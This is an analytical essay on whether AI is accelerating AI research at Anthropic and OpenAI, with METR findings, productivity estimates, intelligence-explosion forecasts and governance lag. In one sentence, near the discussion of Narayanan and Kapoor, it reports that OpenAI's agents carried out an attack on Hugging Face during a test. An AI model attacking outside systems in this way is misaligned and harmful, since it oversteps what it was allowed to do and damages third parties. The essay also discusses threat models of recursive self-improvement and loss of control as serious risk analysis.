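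The historical record used to favour the sceptics more clearly. In November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reported that no system had ever shown sustained self-improvement. Experiments typically produced modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off, and people had devised every major new design since 2023, according to El Louadi. He also cited shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as evidence of diminishing returns. This evidence is weak because scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. AI companies have since reported that their models are speeding up their research, though people still direct it.

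Ord shows that nobody can use growth over a limited period to confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes later. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be alarming, but the curve might never become vertical and could level off the following year.

### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The other five came from other companies and nonprofits.

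Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about what would happen after that. Most researchers at leading companies saw a fairly clear route to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

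In 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. A person can doubt that an explosion will happen and still consider it one of the worst risks because of how severe it would be. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was recognising good ideas, since AI can already produce plenty.

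Participants worried most about speed. In 18 interviews, they said that automated research would make other AI dangers worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Many also expected companies to keep their most useful models for themselves, either to stay ahead of competitors or because the compute would be worth more in their own research. In the study's summary, this group is 17 of the 25 participants, but in its detailed results it is half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. Participants were split on whether governments should set "red lines" for automated research, partly because a precise threshold may not match the danger it is meant to prevent. Almost all favoured requiring companies to be more open about their progress.

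The division between companies and universities is hard to interpret. Company researchers had seen rapid progress firsthand, including some that outsiders had not seen. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, and the companies gain when investors believe in it too. Academics described pressures in the other direction. One said that anyone who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

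The study had only 25 participants and a 14% response rate, so it can show which arguments researchers find convincing, but not how common each view is. One author did most of the classification alone, and Claude, an AI model made by one of the companies in question, sorted the answers for the charts. The interviews also took place when METR's longest measured time horizon was only a few hours. Several participants had said longer horizons would change their minds, and one expected that reaching 40 hours would take about five more doublings.

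## Whether AI research is already speeding up

Field and colleagues asked for opinions because, in 2025, outsiders had almost no measurements of how much AI was helping to build its successors. METR published measurements from Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and OpenAI published measurements of its own research on 18 November. Both companies were using AI for far more of the work than before, but the evidence that progress had sped up was much stronger at Anthropic.

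### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what they had access to, including the benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trains its models, its spending on running agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to share relevant information.

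The main result comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models' scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

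Outsiders could not have seen this clearly. From the public models alone, one can argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

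The result also surprised the METR team, who explain in their summary that they had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's staff had no obvious wish to find this result, though they still disagree about how to read the evidence.

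### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That counts against Benjamin Todd's suspicion that much of the jump in early 2026 came from one unusually large model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but stresses how uncertain the number is. On a simple reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic would have sped up only to about 1.2 times its old pace.

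AI probably contributed less to the speedup at first. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic credited human research for the leap to Mythos Preview. The case that AI is speeding up AI research therefore depends mostly on a few months in 2026, a short time in which to separate one cause from another.

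METR also lists reasons why 1.9 might be wrong. It could be too high because AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and because AECI has at times understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It also found no significant shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, METR changed its mind about these limits several times during the assessment, and it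 has little confidence in its current view.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose any removals. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

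ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The second reason is serious if the speed-up is dangerous, but it also coincides with the company's commercial interest.

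Readers therefore have to trust METR more than METR considers ideal. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the nonprofit is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors may like to hear that a company is moving quickly. But the finding was also awkward for Anthropic, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the industry to slow down.

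Anthropic had been more reserved in an August risk report, where it wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR, which also saw a private version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. METR's headline figure and Anthropic's statement are closer than they look, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with its past pace, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be without AI. If Anthropic's pace in October was 1.9 times its past pace and would have been about 1.2 times without AI, then AI was making progress roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, still less than a factor of two.

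### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI published less about its overall pace but more about the work its agents do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

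| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Research projects usually involve several such tasks in sequence. If an agent had to build a training environment, launch a run and monitor it, and its chances of success on each were independent, it would complete all three only 8% of the time (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79). Agents can still save a great deal of time if a person steps in after each failure, and OpenAI's researchers mostly use them this way.

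Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different tasks. The effect could be large. If an agent does equal amounts of monitoring and systems code, its average success rate is 52%. If monitoring makes up only a fifth of its work, the average falls to 36%, even though its ability is the same.

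OpenAI's earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), showed that monitoring and technical help had become a notably larger share of agents' work. These are the two tasks in the table that agents do best, so the shift would push the overall success rate up. But the report also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work over time, which would push the rate down. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear. The doubling from 23% to 46% is probably a real improvement, but its size is uncertain.

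The September report also announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is important because, between January and July, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

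People also supplied most of the ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models had come from. They credited people with all of those behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea to people. One researcher claimed to be better than AI at judging ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

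Agents are weakest at this kind of judgement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also lists experiment planning and software quality among their problems, and adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

### Why the two companies' figures differ

OpenAI also tracks an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, its frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the general trend since late 2024. If both companies use AI heavily, it is odd that one is progressing at nearly twice its former pace while OpenAI is only about 17% above the general trend.

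Much of the difference probably comes from the baselines. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four public measures show progress speeding up, and that models trained to reason have improved two to three times as fast as other models. The 14-point trend starts in late 2024, when such models were arriving, so it already includes most of that acceleration. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024 and covers a period when the company may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had been gaining 10 points a year, multiplying by 1.9 would bring it to 19, not far above OpenAI's 16.4. If it had been gaining 14, it would now be gaining nearly 27. We can't determine from METR's ratio alone which starting rate is closer to the truth.

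OpenAI's two periods also overlap. If the general trend has matched OpenAI's 16.4 points a year since August 2025 and averages 14 since late 2024, it must have been only about 10 points a year before August 2025. The speed-up would then be a factor of 1.6.

The companies may also differ. Anthropic could have better agents for research, or a set of tests that suits its own models. Still, OpenAI's 1.17 is close to the 1.3 that METR would not be surprised to find at Anthropic. The published evidence is consistent with a modest acceleration at both companies or a large one at Anthropic alone. Neither company's figures show that the whole industry is moving twice as fast.

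### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate. In informal Slack polls in October, those using its best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. Even if every answer were right, progress would not necessarily be 12 times as fast.

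The employees were estimating labour uplift, whereas METR's 1.9 is a progress speed-up, meaning how many times faster the models improve. Several things come between the two. AI helps with only part of the work, so if it makes 55% of a job 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only about twice as fast:

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

The remaining 45% might be spent waiting for training runs, deciding what to try next, and persuading colleagues to share their chips. A careful employee would account for this and answer 2, but people answering a quick poll may think of the tasks where AI helped most.

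According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a company that carefully estimates its uplift at 4 should be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much. The company's staff now report three times that figure.

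Even a true 12-fold uplift in research labour would not by itself make progress 12 times as fast, because experiments also need compute. Economists often model this by raising labour to a power below 1. If 12 times as much labour doubles the pace of progress and everything else stays the same, the power is about 0.28, since 12^0.28 ≈ 2.

People also use AI for work they would never have done by hand, so the speedup can exceed the gain in value. An agent that takes an hour to draw charts that would take a person 12 hours is 12 times as fast. But nobody would have spent 12 hours on those charts, and they may be worth only two hours of a researcher's time. METR (2026) found this gap in a survey published in May, in which the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times.

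OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, a form of question that makes exaggeration harder. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the full team without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive (1 / 0.6). These answers are still opinions, and three months is too short for a team to feel the full loss of its colleagues, but a 1.7-fold gain is much easier to reconcile with a modest speed-up in progress than a 12-fold one.

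### What the amount of code shows

Records of actual work avoid the problem of self-reports but raise others. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software as they had between 2021 and 2024. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

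Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the figure still implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents in all standard economic models, although others at METR disagree. In one simple model of this kind, a researcher's output is multiplied by 8^s, where *s* is the share of their work that is coding. Output doubles if *s* is a third and rises by about half if it is a fifth.

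The assumption about quality is the weak point. If half of the new code is padding, the eightfold increase is really fourfold, and the researcher for whom coding is a third of the job gains a factor of 1.6 instead of 2. METR's *Notes* describe a test in which maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed an automatic check. Anthropic's figure counts only merged code, which has met a stricter standard than that check, but agents may write and review much of it with less human attention than before.

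### The trial in which people felt faster

The best reason to distrust self-reports is a 2025 experiment by METR. It gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, according to the result Willison quotes in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

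So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it and felt like 80. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's employees made an error of the same relative size, their estimate of 12 would shrink to 8, which is still far above 2. Misperception alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between the polls and the index, and the difference between labour and progress must explain much of it.

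The trial provides little evidence about the agents of late 2026, because it tested early-2025 tools with developers who already knew their code extremely well, the setting where help is worth least. In METR's follow-up, the result changed from a slowdown to a speedup. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less.

By then the method was becoming unreliable. The developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to do some of their work without it, so the estimates of the speedup were probably too low. Their refusals suggest that AI had become more useful but don't prove it, because the developers in the first trial also thought, wrongly, that AI was helping them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its search for better ways to measure the effect.

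METR has consistently questioned survey evidence. In May, it criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions, even though the report used the survey to argue that the danger was low. In METR's own survey that month, its staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

### What the extra spending buys

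At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents cost more than $600 a day at list prices in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. For the top tenth of users, the daily cost rose from more than $7,000 to about $23,000 over the same period. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher each day, up from half a workday in May.

Some of the agents' improvement may therefore come from using more of them. An agent that succeeds 23% of the time has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts (1 − 0.77²), which is close to October's 46%. OpenAI doesn't report that its researchers simply repeat failed tasks, but when success rates are given without costs, readers can mistake the effect of higher spending for a better model.

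The same question applies to METR's finding. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but agents also need compute to run, and AI is supposed to be speeding up research through greater use of agents. A speed-up that comes from buying more compute for agents is still real, but it is less likely to keep growing by itself because the company has to keep paying for it.

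OpenAI's spending can't keep growing at its recent rate. If the median researcher's use kept growing by 62% a month, it would cost about $780,000 a day within a year. Falling prices could let companies get more work for the same money, as they have in the past. If prices don't fall fast enough, agents will compete with training runs and paying customers for the same chips.

### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

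An agent that completes the tasks people give it is still far from causing an intelligence explosion. Finishing tasks sooner speeds up research much only if those tasks were holding it back. For an explosion, AI would then have to choose the research as well as carry it out, and each improvement would have to bring the next one sooner. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. It expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the number of experiments, because some steps still need people and compute is scarce.

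METR's result answers part of this objection. AI seems to be helping with things that were holding research back at Anthropic, since the models are improving faster. Faster research could also be dangerous before AI runs all of it. METR criticized Anthropic's February report partly for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. If two years of progress happen in one, there is half as much time to test each new ability, even if people are still in charge of every project.

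But a doubled pace is not yet an explosion, since it could double again or rise no further. The published estimates for Anthropic rose during the autumn from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9, but they are successive attempts to measure roughly the same thing with more data, so they don't show that the pace was still increasing. METR mentions recent signs of further acceleration but can't publish most of the evidence others would need to judge them.

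Several forecasters have brought their dates forward since METR's report. Mowshowitz finds the outlook grim and quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it by the end of that year. Todd assumes that the last parts of research will be about as easy to hand over as the first, but in OpenAI's figures, agents still fail at three-quarters of one ordinary kind of programming. That failure rate may fall, since agents were failing at three-quarters of all two-to-four-hour tasks as recently as March.

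Better data could narrow the disagreement. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers divide their time, and how much of the research budget goes to compute instead of salaries. If AI were taking over research and not just assisting it, researchers should be spending less of their time running experiments and more checking them, and a company should be able to maintain its pace with fewer researchers. Naam points out that Anthropic, where the acceleration appears to be greatest, has released less detail than OpenAI about how its agents perform on real work.

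## Whether society can keep pace

Anthropic's models may be improving about twice as fast as they used to, but it doesn't follow that everyone else has half as long to prepare. A new ability can go unused for years, and people can undo some kinds of harm fairly easily. People who say that AI is moving too fast for society usually run together four speeds:

- how fast AI's abilities improve
- how fast people and organisations adopt AI
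- how fast serious harm grows
- how fast institutions notice the harm and do something effective about it

Society is too slow only if harm from AI develops faster than society can respond. Rapid gains in AI's abilities don't show that this will happen, because it also depends on how quickly those gains lead to harm and how long a response takes.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, writes about robots and other AI with a physical body. He describes a widening gap between the speed of deployment and the much slower pace at which public institutions observe, interpret and respond to its effects. The response time, R, is the total for all three steps. If a harm doubles every *h* months, then by the time the response takes effect it has grown by a factor of

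2^(R/h)

Suppose institutions take 24 months to respond to a harm. A harm that doubles every year will be four times as large by then, and one that doubles every four months will be 64 times as large. If institutions could respond to the faster-growing harm in six months, it would be less than three times as large.

The formula does not help with irreversible harms, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. A response has to be in place before such a harm occurs, so people have to start work on it at least R months ahead, relying on forecasts.

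### An old worry about law and technology

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for situations "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). His 2011 chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* describes how this leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without any meaningful rules.

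*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives examples of obsolete rules. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and many states make it a crime to leave a car unattended, a rule that doesn't suit self-driving cars. Legislators can correct such wording fairly easily, and the article warns against exaggerating these gaps, adding that early attempts to regulate computer networks sometimes went too far. Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, argued in 2007 that careful drafting can't solve the problem in advance, because nobody can write a law that will suit every later technology. She thought the legal system as a whole had to keep adapting.

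David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, explained in 1980 why acting earlier is not a simple remedy. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), scholars see both problems in generative AI, and many of its risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

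*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable. He favoured trial and error in small steps, with designs that are flexible and limit the harm from mistakes, so that technology changes no faster than people can learn. This is good advice for most technologies, and it is roughly how societies came to live with cars and electricity. But it works only if people survive their mistakes and can correct them, and those who fear superintelligence deny that this would be the case.

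Experts mostly expect regulation to keep lagging behind AI. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi study on European AI policy, in which a panel answered questions over several rounds. Of the panel, 81% thought AI was likely or very likely to develop faster than governments could regulate it over the next ten years. Judging by the percentages, the panel had only about 22 people. One of them objected that the complaint about regulation lagging behind innovation is "an old argument and not universally true".

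### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could make the lag far worse than ever. They expect AI to match the combined research effort of all human scientists within about two decades, and perhaps much sooner. Their argument depends most on how fast research effort would grow after that.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) estimated that the amount of research-relevant work AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given quality fell tenfold each year and the chips available for running models grew 2.5-fold. The paper suggests that growth could still average fivefold a year in the decade after AI matches human researchers, even if both trends slow and training runs stop getting bigger. At that rate, the amount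 of research AI could do would grow about ten-million-fold (5^10) over the decade.

They calculate that a century of technological progress in a decade would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort, given that discoveries get harder and researchers duplicate one another's work. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment. Their cautious scenario still exceeds that requirement a thousand times over, so they consider such a decade more likely than not unless the world agrees to slow down.

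To convey what this would be like, they imagine all the changes of 1925 to 2025 happening by 1935. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. People walk on the Moon in 1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the American side had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

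The danger comes from technology speeding up while people think, argue and hold elections at their usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century at its actual pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, including thought and debate, nothing would really change.

A century of progress might be less disruptive than this comparison suggests. According to the reply to the objection about slow experiments, the average could reach a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced fast enough. A century of progress in those fields alone would probably require fewer emergency decisions than one that produced the atomic bomb, antibiotics and the contraceptive pill, but it would still require some. For example, the weaknesses that AI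 found in internet cryptography in 2026 were mathematical results, and governments and companies had to respond to them urgently.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

If AI becomes that capable, it might also help institutions keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, it makes little sense to expand the manual search for new drugs now if AI will soon do it far better. They also see limited value in preparing today for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late in the process.

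Other problems can't be left for more advanced AI to solve, because they arise before it exists. A group could use moderately advanced AI to seize power in a country, and would then control whatever more advanced AI came later. AI could also damage public debate before anyone has AI good enough to protect it.

Some opportunities to act will also close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many of these weapons they build later. New institutions and treaties take years to negotiate. An agreement to share power is easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win. A country with a 20% chance of gaining complete control through AI might gladly trade that chance for a guaranteed 20% share of power, but it would have no reason to share once it had won.

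Officials must also be able and willing to use help from AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models available to the public. A government with such rules would respond at human speed even if much faster advice were available.

### The case that adoption takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think people and institutions change slowly, but they conclude that this slowness delays AI's effects and leaves time to adapt, because AI affects society mainly through the people who use it. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (July 2026), Narayanan still expected AI's large effects to take decades, not months or years.

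"AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides technological change into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using them, and organisations then reorganise around them. Better AI speeds up only some of these stages. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because the gains came only when owners redesigned the buildings, the production lines and the way they hired and trained workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, since developers could not let them learn from crashes as a chess program learns from lost games.

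Counting users can give a false impression of how quickly people are adopting AI. In 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But buying a computer cost far more than opening a chatbot. In slides that summarise the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan notes that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of that time, labour productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%, the range he gives.

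*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. The guide explains that adoption still feels sudden because a new AI ability reaches everyone at once, whereas most people came to the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections improved. People therefore constantly have to decide whether to use AI, even if they usually decide not to.

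Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case about the economy, but it applies poorly to some kinds of harm. They acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their defence against misuse is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. But while a criminal gang can switch to a new model in an afternoon, resilience requires schools, hospitals and power companies to adopt better security, and these organisations adopt things slowly.

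They also maintain that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, before any customer had adopted them. If the test counts as deployment, then deployment no longer provides the decades of delay.

By November 2026 their position had moved closer to that of their critics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the pace to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they criticise people who assume that superintelligence would remove every obstacle. But they also write that institutions need "serious reforms" and that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. If institutions need these reforms before they can cope, slow adoption helps only if people use the time to make them.

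### How fast AI use is growing

The evidence available in late 2026 supports both sides, depending on whose use one counts. Use among ordinary people has grown steadily. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 48% of American voters used AI at least monthly in December 2025, up six points in half a year. Spending has grown much faster. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and businesses rarely increase their spending that much on something they only try out occasionally.

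But wider use of AI has not yet produced a visible jump in productivity, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

AI companies have adopted AI fastest, as the steep rise in OpenAI's own use of agents shows. Their adoption matters more to the argument about superintelligence than the national average rate does, because if AI speeds up its own development, it will do so inside a handful of companies, whose staff are keen to use it and don't have to rebuild factories to do so.

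### What has happened to jobs

Job loss is the harm people can measure best, and so far it has been limited. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it when it was the real reason.

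Studies disagree about how AI has affected young workers' employment. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, 2026). In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) finds no discernible fall in the total number of workers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

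These results are compatible if AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners and leaves existing staff in place. That would be a slower and narrower harm than mass unemployment, and governments would have time to respond. It would also be harder to notice, because jobs that are never advertised don't make the news as large layoffs do. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, researchers still disagreed about whether the effect existed. Observing a problem, the first step in responding to it, can therefore take a long time even when the harm is ordinary and statisticians already collect the data.

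### Patching in a hurry

In cybersecurity, by contrast, AI has forced institutions to move much faster, and some have struggled. Microsoft's security release for November 2026 fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). By then, researchers and companies had published more than 100,000 flaws across all software, over twice the total for all of 2025. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

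Finding flaws is good if defenders fix them before attackers exploit them. But Observer's columnist, who works with technology executives, says that installing a fix at once may break something staff had no time to test. Testing it properly leaves the system exposed, and attackers begin exploiting some flaws within days. Having many fixes to install makes this choice much harder. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 6% with 63 fixes (1 − 0.999^63) and 71% with 1,235.

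Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Many people suspected that AI had caused the outages, which were the worst such run since 2013 by one researcher's count in TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026).

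The official explanations connect AI to only part of the disruption. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said NSA staff patched the agency's system after an alert about flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and the system then failed to come back up. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer and said AI agents were not the cause. The other organisations mentioned software bugs, updates and overloaded equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

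According to the Transportation Department, the aviation failure happened when a router flooded the air traffic network while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre. This cause was nearly the opposite of hurried patching. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had cited American air traffic control as an example of an institution stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology.

The NSA outage is therefore the only reasonably good evidence that AI pushed an institution into acting too fast. It shows that a quick response can itself cause harm. The harm was modest, and staff repaired most of these systems within hours or days, so the episode is weak evidence of how society would cope with damage it could not undo.

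### Laws against the calendar

Lawmaking is much slower than patching. The table gives the number of months from a law's formal proposal until its main duties apply, except for Illinois, where the count starts at the governor's signature. The last column shows how much longer the tasks AI can complete would get in that time if their length doubled every seven months, the slower of the usual estimates.

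| Law | Start | Duties apply | Months | Growth in AI's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 52 | about 170-fold |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | about 3-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | about 9-fold |
| Illinois's SB 315, yearly audits | July 2026 | 2028 | at least 18 | about 6-fold |

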